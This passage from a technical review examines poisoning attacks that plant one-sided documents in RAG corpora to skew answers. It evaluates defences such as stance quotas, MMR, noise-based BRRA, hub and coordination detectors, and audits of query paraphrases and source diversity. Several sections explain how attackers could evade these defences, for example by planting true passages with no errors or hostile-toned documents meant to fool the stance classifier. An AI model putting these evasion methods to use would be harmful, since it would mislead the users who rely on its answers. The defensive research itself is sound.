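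| Opposing, 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the improvement comes from the quota, which alone brings the score closer to 0 by 0.186 to 0.287, compared with 0.019 to 0.130 for the instruction alone. Telling the model to weigh both sides doesn't supply documents that the retriever left out.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest attacks, where planted documents made up 6.4% of the ProCon material. The score moved about 0.11 closer to 0 for the attacks in each direction, but these two results, unlike the other six, were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the largest attack in favour, the confidence interval for the final score runs from −0.067 to +0.113, so a modest bias could remain.

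The method also worked with the four models from other companies, although all four scores were still slightly positive, between +0.045 and +0.063, when supporting documents were planted. Yang and colleagues do not determine the cause, which might be the models' own leanings, the model that labels the answers, or a difference in style between the two sets of planted documents.

#### Time and answer quality

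Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a GPU, about 1.5% of the 5.9 seconds the language model typically needed to write an answer. On a CPU it took almost a second, or 16%. If a category is short of documents and the classifier has to label all 50, the CPU needs 3.8 seconds.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the method does harm in normal use by comparing answers with and without it on the unmanipulated corpus. GPT-5.4 rated the answers blind on a scale from 1 to 5.

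| Quality | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.72 | 4.88 |
| Support from the sources | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Accuracy | 4.79 | 4.76 |
| Coverage of arguments | 4.00 | 4.51 |

Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also gave the method slightly higher average marks on all four qualities, though they agreed on which answer was better overall in only 60% of pairs. The gain in coverage is almost guaranteed, since the method selects documents from both sides and asks the model to weigh them. Support and accuracy barely changed, which is more useful to know because it suggests that the quota doesn't sharply reduce relevance the way MMR did in the other experiment. All the questions were contested, however, so the ratings don't show how the quota affects other kinds of question.

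### Why fewer planted documents can leave more bias

Yang and colleagues also compared the quota with MMR and with a random choice of five documents from the top 20. None of these runs used the extra instruction. In each cell, the first number is the average count of planted documents among the five, and the second is the stance score of the answers.

| Selection | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
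|---|---|---|
| Top five | 1.743, +0.373 | 1.424, −0.325 |
| Random five | 1.267, +0.330 | 1.152, −0.234 |
| MMR | 1.048, +0.197 | 0.900, −0.148 |
| Quota | 1.181, +0.153 | 0.986, +0.038 |

MMR admitted the fewest planted documents, whether they supported or opposed the proposition. But when they opposed it, MMR left a score of −0.148, while the quota left a score closer to zero (+0.038) despite admitting slightly more planted documents (0.986 against 0.900). The likely reason is that MMR selects for varied wording rather than varied stance, so a place it takes from a planted document can go to a genuine document on the same side. The quota reserves places for the other side, so it can offset a planted document that gets in.

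The quota's advantage over MMR is clear only in this direction. With supporting documents planted, the difference was 0.043 and its confidence interval included 0. The comparison also favours the quota a little, because MMR was limited to the top 20 while the quota could draw from the top 50.

An investigator who judged defences by how many planted documents they blocked would rank MMR above the quota in both directions, although MMR left the answers more biased on average in both.

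### When the classifier mistakes one side for the other

A quota depends on accurate labels. At least one of the final five documents was mislabelled for 30.5% of questions in the corpus with supporting documents planted, and for 23.3% in the corpus with opposing documents planted. The answers to these questions leaned further towards the attacker's side than the other answers in all six comparisons (no defence, the quota alone and the full method, in each corpus). The difference was clear only for the quota alone with opposing documents planted, where it was 0.237. The other five differences ranged from 0.011 to 0.132, and their confidence intervals included 0.

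In one case, the method increased the number of planted documents from three to four. The topic was electronic voting machines, and the question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. Two planted documents supported the machines by attacking the alternative, online voting, with words such as "condemns" and "disaster". The classifier detected the hostile tone but not its target, so it labelled both documents as opposing. They then filled the two places meant for opposing documents, leaving a final set of four supporting documents and one neutral one.

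Yang and colleagues did not write their planted documents to fool the classifier, but an attacker who knew about the quota could. A supporter of the congestion charge might plant true passages about the failures of road-widening schemes elsewhere. If the classifier labeled them as opposing the charge, they would fill the places reserved for its critics.

### Equal places for unequal evidence

The main objection to a quota is that it creates false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news writing, defines this as presenting opposing views as equally credible when a clear consensus or the evidence favours one side. Suppose 45 of 50 retrieved passages on the HPV vaccine support its safety for adolescents and five raise concerns. A random selection of five would usually include four or five reassuring passages. The quota would take two of each kind,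 searching down to rank 50 if necessary to find the second worrying one.

Giving each side equal places also removes information. A resident who knows that she has a fair sample can learn from its mix. In the earlier calculation, four favourable findings and one unfavourable one raised her probability that the charge works to 0.77. Under the quota she receives two of each whether the literature divides 60 to 40 or 90 to 10, so the mix is not evidence, and she would have to judge the strength of the individual findings instead. Telling the language model how many of the 20 candidates supported each side would restore some of this information, but that count would include any planted passages.

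The quota can even help an attacker whose position has almost no support. Two planted passages anywhere in the first 50 can be enough to fill two of the five places, provided that few genuine passages on the same side rank above them. Without the quota, the attacker would have to outrank many genuine passages to gain a second place.

The method, however, is meant for contested questions, which Yang and colleagues define as those with no universally accepted answer and with evidence for more than one position. All 210 of their test questions came from a public list of controversial issues. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* similarly says that presenting both sides suits opinions and interpretations but not verifiable facts. Equal places are defensible when the question is whether the city should keep the charge, because people can accept all ten findings and still disagree about how to weigh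 cleaner air against the burden on low earners. But no question in the experiment had lopsided evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the quota does when an operator applies it too widely.

The instruction might limit that harm, since it calls for balance only if the question is genuinely contested, and leaves that judgement to the language model. There is slight evidence that models can maintain a consensus position under pressure. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models did not resort to false balance when users expressed scepticism about science, and a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But that pressure came from the user's message, which is different from having to answer only from five passages, two of them sceptical.

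#### Matching the corpus instead

Agrawal and colleagues propose that retrieved passages should reflect the spread of opinion in the population, which they estimate from the corpus. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If 70% of the corpus favours the charge (+1) and 30% opposes it (−1), four favourable passages and one unfavourable one are 0.2 away from that mix, because a tenth of the distribution has to move two points, from +1 to −1. The quota's mix of two, two and one is 0.4 away.

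Their system has a language model label the opinions in each document before indexing. On seller forums and hotel reviews, this brought the retrieved mix of sentiment 18% to 48% closer to that of the corpus. They did not test it against an attacker, who could shift the corpus's mix by planting passages. If someone adds 20 favourable passages to five favourable and five unfavourable ones, 83% of the corpus favours the charge. The retrieved set that best matches this corpus has four favourable passages for each unfavourable one, so it reproduces the manipulation.

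An operator therefore has to choose which error to risk. A target taken from the corpus changes with the evidence, but an attacker can also shift it by adding or removing material. A fixed quota resists planting because it ignores how much material each side has, but this also makes it misrepresent questions on which the evidence is lopsided.

### Who decides what is contested

Whoever compiles a public list of controversies decides which questions count as controversial. Anyone who could get a settled question onto the list would guarantee the losing side places among the retrieved passages. A local dispute, such as the one over the congestion charge, may never appear on the list.

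An operator could instead decide when to apply the quota by checking the corpus for disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues chose their test topics this way, keeping only those that scored above a threshold for mixed sentiment. But an attacker could then turn the quota on for a settled question by planting enough dissent, or turn it off for an open question by removing the dissent.

Questions also combine facts and values. "Did the charge reduce traffic?" has an answer, even if the bridge closure makes it hard to find, while "Should the city keep the charge?" depends partly on what residents want. A single search may return passages on both. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a question about shipping rates, for which a retriever over a sellers' forum returns both complaints and the official schedule. A quota that treated the schedule as one stance among several would do harm, so the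 operator has to decide whether to apply a quota for each question, and perhaps for each claim within it.

### When one side has gone from the corpus

If someone has removed the five unfavourable findings, the first 50 results contain no opposing passage, so the rule fills the empty places with favourable ones. The resident receives the same one-sided case as before, though the operator may advertise the system as balanced.

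When the program finds no passages on one side, it can report that it searched to rank 50 without finding any. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the quota went unfilled in only 10 of 420 cases, on two topics, and the missing category was always the neutral one. If a search on a question known to be contested found no opposing document, that would be a good reason to consult another index.

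How often this happens without manipulation depends on the corpus. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 results of several retrievers and used a model to check whether they included every perspective on each question. They did for 63% of questions on Wikipedia, 81% on pages from Google and 89% on a large snapshot of the web. So with Wikipedia as the corpus, at least one perspective would be missing for more than a third of questions even though nobody had removed it. Some of these gaps may be errors by the model that checked the passages.

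A careful censor can avoid leaving empty places in the quota. If the censor hides the findings on lost sales, collection costs and the burden on low earners, but leaves those on the ring road and the night-shift buses, two unfavourable findings remain to fill the quota.

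## Experiments that compare results across queries and retrievers

Quotas and similarity penalties work on the results of one search, but an auditor can also run several searches and compare the results. Someone who writes pages for the question "Should the city keep the congestion charge?" may not have foreseen "Is the congestion charge worth retaining?", so their pages may rank first for the first wording and much lower for the second.

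How much lower the attacker's passages rank should depend on how well the attacker guessed the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies this by controlling how many of the question's terms the attacker knows. The analysis also accounts for question length, since two known words are half of a four-word question but only a sixth of a twelve-word one.

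### Ways to repeat a search

The simplest test is to paraphrase the question. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026), which tests attacks on systems that search both images and text, uses GPT-4.1 mini to reword each question without changing its meaning, constraints or specificity. A rewording that adds a constraint, such as "Should the city keep the charge for low earners?", asks a new question, and a system that hasn't been manipulated should return different passages for it. An auditor can also replace a leading question, such as "What has the congestion charge achieved?", with a neutral one, such as "What effects has the congestion charge had?"

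Asking the opposite question as well helps separate the effect of a query's wording from the lean of the corpus. Suppose the passages retrieved for "Should the city keep the charge?" have an average stance of +0.6 and those for "Should the city abolish the charge?" have an average of −0.2, where positive means favourable to the charge in both cases. Half the sum of the two averages, +0.2, is their shared lean, and half the difference, 0.4, is the effect of the wording. An auditor who asked only the first question would measure a lean of +0.6, three times the shared lean.

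The other two probes keep the question the same. One runs a second retriever on the same corpus to test the ranking. The other runs the same retriever on an earlier copy of the index to check for changes in the corpus. An operator could save a copy of the index before adding each batch of new documents, then rerun a fixed list of questions.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a defence in which GPT-4o mini paraphrases the user's question and the system searches and answers using only the paraphrase. This may push a planted passage out of the top five results, but it produces only one set of results, so an auditor has nothing to compare it to.

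### A worked comparison

Suppose the two wordings of the resident's question return these passages, three of them from pages that the press office planted.

| Rank | "Should the city keep the congestion charge?" | "Is the congestion charge worth retaining?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New tram line (planted) | Fall in traffic |
| 2 | Cleaner air (planted) | Traffic on the ring road |
| 3 | Faster buses (planted) | New tram line (planted) |
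| 4 | Fall in traffic | Lost sales in small shops |
| 5 | Traffic on the ring road | Fewer injuries |

The lists share three of their five passages, an overlap of 0.6. This ignores order, although all three shared passages changed places. *Rank-biased overlap*, a standard measure for comparing rankings, gives more weight to the top:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

*A_d* is the share of the top *d* results that the two lists have in common, and *p*, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights fall. In the example, *A_d* for the first five ranks is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5. With *p* = 0.8 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1 over five ranks, the result is 0.21.

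Neither measure takes account of stance. The first list has four favourable passages and one unfavourable one, an average of +0.6. The second has three favourable and two unfavourable, an average of +0.2. Replacing a single favourable passage with an unfavourable one is enough to cause this 0.4 drop, so an auditor needs to test many paraphrases and run the same test on comparable questions whose results nobody is likely to have manipulated. In commercial systems, low overlap is normal even between two runs of the same question, as Chen and Koudas found with ChatGPT.

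### BRRA, a defence with the name of an attack

BRRA, one of the defences Wu and Saxena compare, repeats the search automatically. It adds random noise to the question's embedding to make several variants, retrieves passages for the original and each variant, and favours passages that appear often and rank high. The table covers the negative direction and the DeepSeek model, with shifts converted from percentages to changes in the polarization score.

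| | No defence | BRRA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of the top five, nothing planted | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Relevant share, 10 passages planted | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shift in retrieved passages, 10 planted | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Shift in answers, 1 planted | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Shift in answers, 10 planted | 0.079 | 0.075 |

BRRA did almost nothing to reduce the skew. One reported figure is hard to reconcile with this result. With ten passages planted, the planted share of the top five was only 0.20, compared with 0.98 without a defence. For that to be correct, the other four places would have to hold genuine pages that were almost never relevant, yet skewed the set as strongly as planted ones do. The planted shares for five and ten passages are also identical, in both directions, to those that Wu and Saxena report for their own filter, BiasDef, so BRRA's row may contain a copying error.

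The name BRRA comes from *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), where it stands for Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack. The attack generates documents that encourage stereotyped answers, moves their embeddings closer to the question, and turns the biased answers into further documents. The same paper tests a two-stage defence, and its first stage is the noise method that Wu and Saxena tested under the attack's name.

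In the original defence, *f(d)* is the share of all the searches, original and noisy, that return passage *d*, and *r(d)* is its average rank in those searches. Its score is

$$S(d)=\omega_1 f(d)+\frac{\omega_2}{r(d)}$$

where the two weights ω are settings. Wang and colleagues expect planted documents to lose their high ranks when the query changes. But if a planted passage stays first in every noisy search, it gets the highest possible score.

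Wang and colleagues' own test of the noise stage gave mixed results. It ran four language models on positively and negatively worded questions about gender stereotypes. The share of stereotyped answers fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and wording. For Llama-3-8B on positive questions it fell from 92% to 45%, while for GPT-4o mini it rose from 57% to 64%. These starting rates are calculated from the reported improvements, and they don't match the 80% reported for both models in the main results for the attack. The samples also seem very small, since rates such as 0.6364 and 0.4545 match 7/11 and 5/11.

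The test provides little evidence about true passages in any case. The attack rewards documents for citing invented studies, and an attacker who can only add text to a corpus cannot move its embeddings.

### Why random noise barely changes the ranking

The encoder that Wu and Saxena used produces 768 numbers per text, and they set the noise to be as long as the question's embedding. Suppose the question *q*, a passage *d* and the noise *n* are all vectors of length 1. Before rescaling, the noisy question's similarity to the passage is

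$$(q+n)\cdot d=q\cdot d+n\cdot d$$

The last term is the only change. For noise in a random direction in *m* dimensions, it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is 0.036 when *m* = 768. In two dimensions, the standard deviation would be 0.71, enough to rearrange almost any ranking. With hundreds of dimensions, most of the noise points in directions unrelated to a given passage.

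Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the noisy question, which is about √2 because the noise is almost at right angles to the question. This reduces every passage's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

Wu and Saxena explain this slightly differently, saying that the noisy question remains very similar to the original, "e.g., >0.9". If the noise vector is as long as the question's embedding, the similarity is about 1/√2, or 0.71. It stays above 0.9 only if the noise vector is less than about half as long as the embedding. Their conclusion that the results barely change can still be right, because the order depends on the gaps between the passages' scores, which noise affects much less than it affects the question's embedding.

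For example, suppose a planted passage has a similarity of 0.85 to the question, a genuine one has 0.80, and the two have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The noise typically changes the gap between their scores by about 0.023, so they swap places in only about 1.4% of noisy searches. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.05, they would swap in about a third of them. Noise therefore mostly reorders passages that were nearly tied, and combining several noisy searches tends to restore the original order.

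Much stronger noise would change the ranking, but more or less at random. Wang and colleagues draw each component of the noise from a standard normal distribution and multiply it by a strength δ, whose value they don't report. If δ were 1 and the question's vector had length 1, the noise would be about 28 times as long as that vector. The two papers may therefore have tested very different amounts of noise.

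Adding random noise to a question is a poor substitute for paraphrasing it, because a change of wording can change a passage's score far more than noise of the same size. In the earlier toy example, moving the question by 0.3 towards the favourable side cut the unfavourable passage's score by 0.15, while a random move of 0.3 in 768 dimensions would typically change it by about 0.01.

### Trying a second retriever

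Wang and colleagues ran their attack on BM25, which matches words, and on a smaller and a larger version of the embedding model E5. All three retrievers returned at least one planted document for every question. Both E5 versions always ranked a planted document first, while BM25 did so only about 80% of the time in some conditions.

The planted documents probably succeed with BM25 because of their wording, since a text written to answer a question usually shares many words with that question. Moving the embeddings can't explain this success because BM25 doesn't use them. Two retrievers that agree on a passage may therefore both be responding to the same planted text.

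Comparing different ways of preparing documents may reveal more. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that many systems split documents into chunks and rerank the results with a second model, and that attacks designed for simpler systems can fail at these steps. An auditor could index the same corpus with two chunk lengths and look for passages that rank high with only one. But the paper also presents an attack, CRCP, that accounts for chunking and reranking, so this test would work best against an attacker who doesn't know how the system is built.

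A second retriever is most useful when someone may have altered the first. But unaltered encoders also rank the same corpus differently, so the auditor first has to measure how often results from two trusted encoders differ on similar questions.

### Passages that turn up for too many questions

An auditor with results from thousands of questions can look for passages that appear unusually often. In embedding spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some items, called *hubs*, naturally lie close to many others. An attacker can also create a hub deliberately. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which a single item, built using 100 random queries, was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

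Their detector runs 10,000 queries and records the top 20 results for each. In a collection of about 5,000 items, the average item appears about 40 times, while one retrieved for 20% of queries appears 2,000 times. The detector gives more weight to high ranks and measures how far each item lies from the median. It also checks whether the item appears for unrelated topics and whether it keeps its place when noise is added to the queries. The detector treats an item that keeps its place as more suspicious, whereas the noise defence ranks it higher.

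On two image collections, the detector found nine of ten planted hubs by flagging 10 items out of about 5,000. It had to flag 20 to find the tenth, so half the flags were wrong. On a collection of financial texts, it found all five hubs with five flags. Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary web passages. None scored above 10, while the planted hubs in their other tests scored between 13 and 17. This suggests that a threshold of 10 would cause few false alarms, but they didn't plant any hubs among the million passages to test whether it would catch them there.

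These error rates don't carry over to true but one-sided text. The researchers built the hubs as embeddings, without writing any passages, and the strongest ones attracted queries on almost every subject. A true passage about the congestion charge can't match questions about cookery or tax law.

A hub confined to one topic is a closer comparison. In one test, Habler and colleagues placed ten of these alongside 15 harmless hubs that matched all kinds of queries. When the detector was limited to ten flags, all ten went to harmless hubs. When it used only queries on the targeted topic, it found all ten topic-specific hubs. The operator therefore has to know which topic to check. Even then, an honest overview of the charge might be retrieved for almost every question about it, just as a planted page would be.

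Detection also gets harder as planted items become more common. Habler and colleagues measured how often a planted item scores higher than an ordinary one (guessing would give 0.5). In a collection of medical abstracts, this fell from 1.00 when at most 2% of the items were planted to 0.75 when 20% were. Planted documents that are rare in the whole corpus can be common among those on their topic, as they were in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Scanning only one topic's documents could therefore make them harder to detect.

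#### Unequal access to the top five

A passage's *retrievability* is the number of questions for which it reaches the top-k. The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequal retrievability is across the whole corpus. It is 0 if every passage appears equally often and approaches 1 if a few passages take nearly all the top-k places.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions about the charge and the system returns five of the ten findings each time. If every finding appears 50 times, the Gini coefficient is 0. If the five favourable findings appear 90 times each and the five unfavourable ones 10 times each, it is 0.40. The coefficient is also 0.40 if the five findings that appear 90 times come from both sides, so the auditor would have to compare retrievability with stance to see which side gains. The measure counts only passages still in the index, so removed passages would not affect it.

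Habler and colleagues use the Gini coefficient differently, to measure how concentrated one item's appearances are in a single topic. A high value is a sign of a targeted hub, but most legitimate specialist pages would have one too.

### When consistent results are a bad sign

An attacker can plant documents that suit several wordings of a question. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the same planted documents influenced answers to several questions on a topic. The more thoroughly planted passages cover a topic, the less the results change when an auditor rewords the question. A system that always returned the same five favourable findings would show perfect overlap between queries and no change in stance.

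The table gives the results an auditor might expect from three of the probes in the city's case. These are predictions, not experimental findings.

| What happened | Reworded question | Second retriever | Earlier index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone planted pages for one wording | Less skew | Perhaps less skew | Less skew |
| Someone planted pages for the whole topic | Same skew | Same skew | Less skew |
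| Someone removed unfavourable passages | Same skew | Same skew | Less skew |
| Researchers published new favourable findings | Same skew | Same skew | Less skew |
| Someone altered the retriever | Perhaps less skew | Less skew | Same skew |
| The literature has always been lopsided | Same skew | Same skew | Same skew |

The skew may persist with reworded queries and a second retriever but be smaller in the earlier index. Three histories produce this pattern, and one of them involves no manipulation. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find out what changed between the two copies of the index and who made the changes.

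Agreement among the passages in a single result can mislead for the same reason. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li and Guo (2026) tested attacks with three planted passages on questions from a factual question-answering dataset. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the five.

Their detector, CoordGuard, looks for a tight group of passage embeddings close to the question, whether or not the passages are true. Filtering every query with it reduced the attack success rate to 16.7%, but also lowered accuracy on unattacked questions by 13.6 percentage points. Because the detector relies on how close embeddings are, it might also catch true passages written as variations on one text, but it probably wouldn't catch five findings on different subjects.

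*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector, TRACE, that instead looks for words that recur across the retrieved documents and strongly influence the model's output. It then checks that influence in a second step. On factual questions, this can reveal the answer the attacker wanted. A one-sided case for the congestion charge may have no such word, since each passage can support the same conclusion with a different fact.

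### Honest answers also change with the wording

A change in results between two wordings of a query isn't proof of manipulation either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on health questions worded in three ways. The neutral version was a plain question, such as "Can dupixent treat eczema?" The other two assumed an answer. One began "My doctor told me that" and asked how the treatment works, and the other ended "I don't believe that. Right?" Whether each assumption was correct depended on whether the treatment works.

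The researchers chose the documents themselves and gave the model the same ones for all three versions, so differences in retrieval can't explain any change in the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the medical evidence on 27 general health questions. "Harmful" documents are those human assessors judged to contradict that evidence.

| Model and document | Correct assumption | Neutral question | Incorrect assumption |
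|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no document | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5, no document | 85.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, no document | 81.6 | 63.0 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4.1, helpful document | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1, harmful document | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, harmful document | 53.1 | 33.7 | 22.9 |

An incorrect assumption lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 22 points even with no document to mislead it. The size of that drop is uncertain because the test had only 27 questions. The confidence interval for the 66.7% accuracy runs from 48.1% to 85.2%. A helpful document removed most of the effect. When the document was harmful, the DeepSeek model's accuracy was 30 points lower with an incorrect assumption than with a correct one.

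The effect did not appear when GPT-4.1 answered 22 questions about COVID-19 with no document. It scored 90.8% with either assumption and 86.3% on the neutral version. The versions also differ in more than their assumptions, since explaining how a treatment works is a different task from judging whether it works.

An auditor who compares only answers could therefore mistake a model's response to the user's tone for a change in retrieval. Saving the retrieved passages with each answer helps the auditor tell the two apart. If the resident asks whether the city should keep the charge and then adds "I've heard it works, but I don't believe that", the system might retrieve the same five passages and still give a less favourable answer.

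## Source diversity and audits of deployed systems

An auditor who has saved the retrieved passages can also check who published them. The resident has five separate reasons to believe the congestion charge works if five unrelated organisations each produced evidence that it does, but she may have only one if the city's press office runs all five websites.

### Measuring the diversity of sources

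The simplest measure is the number of different sources. It ignores their shares, so a source that supplies 96 of 100 citations counts the same as one that supplies a single citation. Measures of concentration use the share *pᵢ* of the citations that each source *i* supplies. The best known is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to assess mergers:

$$HHI=\sum_i p_i^2$$

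It is 1 when one source supplies everything and approaches 0 when many small sources share the citations. Regulators write the shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of equally large sources. Entropy uses the same shares:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The result is in bits. It is 0 for a single source and log₂ *k* for *k* sources with equal shares.

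| How the auditor groups the resident's five passages | Sources | HHI | Effective number | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By website | 5 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.32 bits |
| By owner, if one organisation runs three of the websites | 3 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 1.37 bits |
| By owner, if one organisation runs all five | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 bits |

The choice of formula matters little here. All three measures give the press office's five websites the best possible score when the auditor groups by website and the worst possible score when she groups by owner.

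On larger collections, the number of owners and the HHI can give conflicting results. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compiled the owners of 9,761 news websites and measured how web traffic divides among them. They found 215 owners in the United Kingdom and 26 in Türkiye, but the British market is more concentrated (an HHI of 1,877, compared with 1,360 in Türkiye) because the BBC receives 40% of the traffic. Across countries, grouping websites by owner raised the HHI by a median factor of 1.30.

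The auditor also has to measure source diversity for each answer separately. Suppose a system answers questions about 100 policies, each run by a different office, and takes every passage on a policy from the office that runs it. The HHI by owner over all the answers is 0.01, which looks very diverse, but each answer draws on only one organisation.

Sources with different owners can still share the same opinion. Five unconnected owners may all favour the charge, and a single newspaper may publish all ten findings. Counting sources therefore complements counting stances but can't replace it.

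### Signs that one organisation runs several websites

An auditor can look for common control in several kinds of evidence, each with gaps.

| Evidence | What can suggest common control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | The same company owns several sites | Hidden owners, recent sales and sites with no record |
| Domain registration and hosting | The same name, registration date or server | Owners who use privacy services; unrelated sites can also share a server |
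| Publication times | Pages on one subject appear within minutes of each other | An operator who staggers them; unrelated sites also react to the same news |
| Shared text | The same sentences, misprints or page templates | Text that a language model has reworded; unrelated newspapers also print the same agency reports |

Ownership records are the most direct evidence, but they are often missing. Using Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, Carragher and Carley found owners for only 43% of 22,928 candidate news domains. They compared 638 of these ownership records with an independent directory of American newspapers, and 73.5% agreed. Agreement rose to 93.6% when they allowed for one recent change of owner, so most of the errors were sales that Wikipedia's editors had not yet recorded.

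A website with no ownership record may still share an owner with other sites. If two of the resident's five sites share an owner and the other three have no record, the five could have anywhere from one to four owners, and the entropy lies between 0 and 1.92 bits. Reporting this range is more honest than counting each unknown owner as separate.

The auditor must also decide what counts as one owner. Carragher and Carley treat all of a country's state-controlled outlets as having one owner, because counting them separately would make the market look more competitive than it is. A similar rule for the city would count the press office, the transport department and the publicly owned bus company as one owner, although their staff may disagree about the charge.

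Finally, separate owners can publish the same material. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that ChatGPT had cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. Ownership records for that website would not have identified RT as the source.

### Why shared truths say little about copying

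Researchers in data integration, which combines databases that may contradict each other, have worked out how much agreement between two sources counts as evidence of copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the observation that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Two careful sources that have no contact will therefore agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake.

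In their model, an independent source gets an item wrong with probability ε, and *n* false answers are equally likely. A copier takes each item from the other source with probability *c* and otherwise finds its own answer. Two independent sources both give the true answer with probability (1 − ε)². If one copies from the other, the probability is *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)². Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which one shared truth multiplies the odds of copying:

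$$F_{\text{true}}=1-c+\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The same steps for a shared false answer, which independent sources give with probability ε²/*n*, lead to

$$F_{\text{false}}=1-c+\frac{cn}{\varepsilon}$$

When the two sources give different answers, the factor is 1 − *c*. In their main test, Dong and colleagues set *c* to 0.8, ε to 0.2, *n* to 100, and the prior probability that any two sources are dependent to 0.2.

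| Observation | Factor | Probability of copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One shared false answer | 400 | 0.99 |
| One shared true answer | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Five shared true answers | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| One item with different answers | 0.2 | 0.05 |

If the sources never make mistakes, ε is 0 and the factor for a shared truth is 1, so the probability of copying is still 0.2 after fifty shared truths. Someone who plants only true passages therefore removes the strongest evidence of copying, along with the errors a fact-checker could find.

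Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for computer science books. Taking the most common author list gave the right answer for 71 of 100 books. Giving less weight to stores that seemed to copy raised this to 83, and also considering each store's accuracy raised it to 87. These results support the method for finding correct author lists, but they don't show how many of the 508 pairs of stores it identified as dependent had really copied.

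In a simulation in the same paper, colluding sources tried to establish one false value against 25 other sources. When the first colluding source was otherwise free of errors and the rest copied everything from it, 1,000 colluding sources were not enough. When the rest copied only 80% and filled in the remainder at random, four were enough. A little variation between websites can thus make a colluding network look like several reliable sources.

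#### Evidence that remains when there are no errors

*Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010), a later paper by the same group, also counts it as evidence of copying if two sources cover the same rarely covered items or share an unusual format. An auditor can look for both signs in a set of true passages.

An obscure fact shared by two websites is better evidence of copying than a common one, even when both facts are true. Suppose 80% of websites about the congestion charge mention the 15% fall in traffic, but only 2% mention that the revenue paid for a tram line. If one site mentions both facts, then in a simplified version of the calculation, a site that copies 80% of its material mentions the traffic with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is 1.2 times the usual rate. It mentions the tram line with probability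 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.804, about 40 times the usual rate.

Dependence of this kind can also have innocent explanations. Two journalists may have read the same press release, and a copied page can be an honest summary. Writers who share an opinion may also choose the same facts independently. If two supporters of the charge each pick their five best arguments from the ten findings, they will both pick the five favourable ones.

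An auditor can also check the five websites' pages on other subjects for shared errors, such as the same misspelt name or mistranslation. A shared error there is as strong evidence as one in the bookstore data.

### What audits of AI search products have found

The best large audit of citations uses questions from real users. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang (2025), who is not the Yang who tested planted documents and stance quotas, analysed 24,069 conversations from a website where people compare the answers of two AI search models. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and contain 366,087 citations by 12 models. Of these citations, 9% are to news outlets, and the table covers only those.

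| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share of left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share of right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

OpenAI's models took 22.8% of their news citations from Reuters. Google and Perplexity are harder to rank by concentration, because Google's top 20 outlets account for a larger share of its citations, but its Gini coefficient is lower. Perplexity cites many outlets only once or twice, which raises its coefficient. An auditor who reported only one of the two measures could make either company look more concentrated, depending on the measure chosen.

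The political scores describe each outlet's audience, based on the voter registrations of Twitter users who shared its links, so a neutral report from a left-leaning outlet counts as left-leaning. Most of the questions were not about politics. Yang also had no list of the other pages the systems could have cited, and notes that an outside study of this kind can't identify the cause of the pattern. Earlier audits found a similar lean in Google's ordinary search results, so part of the pattern may come from the search engines that AI products use.

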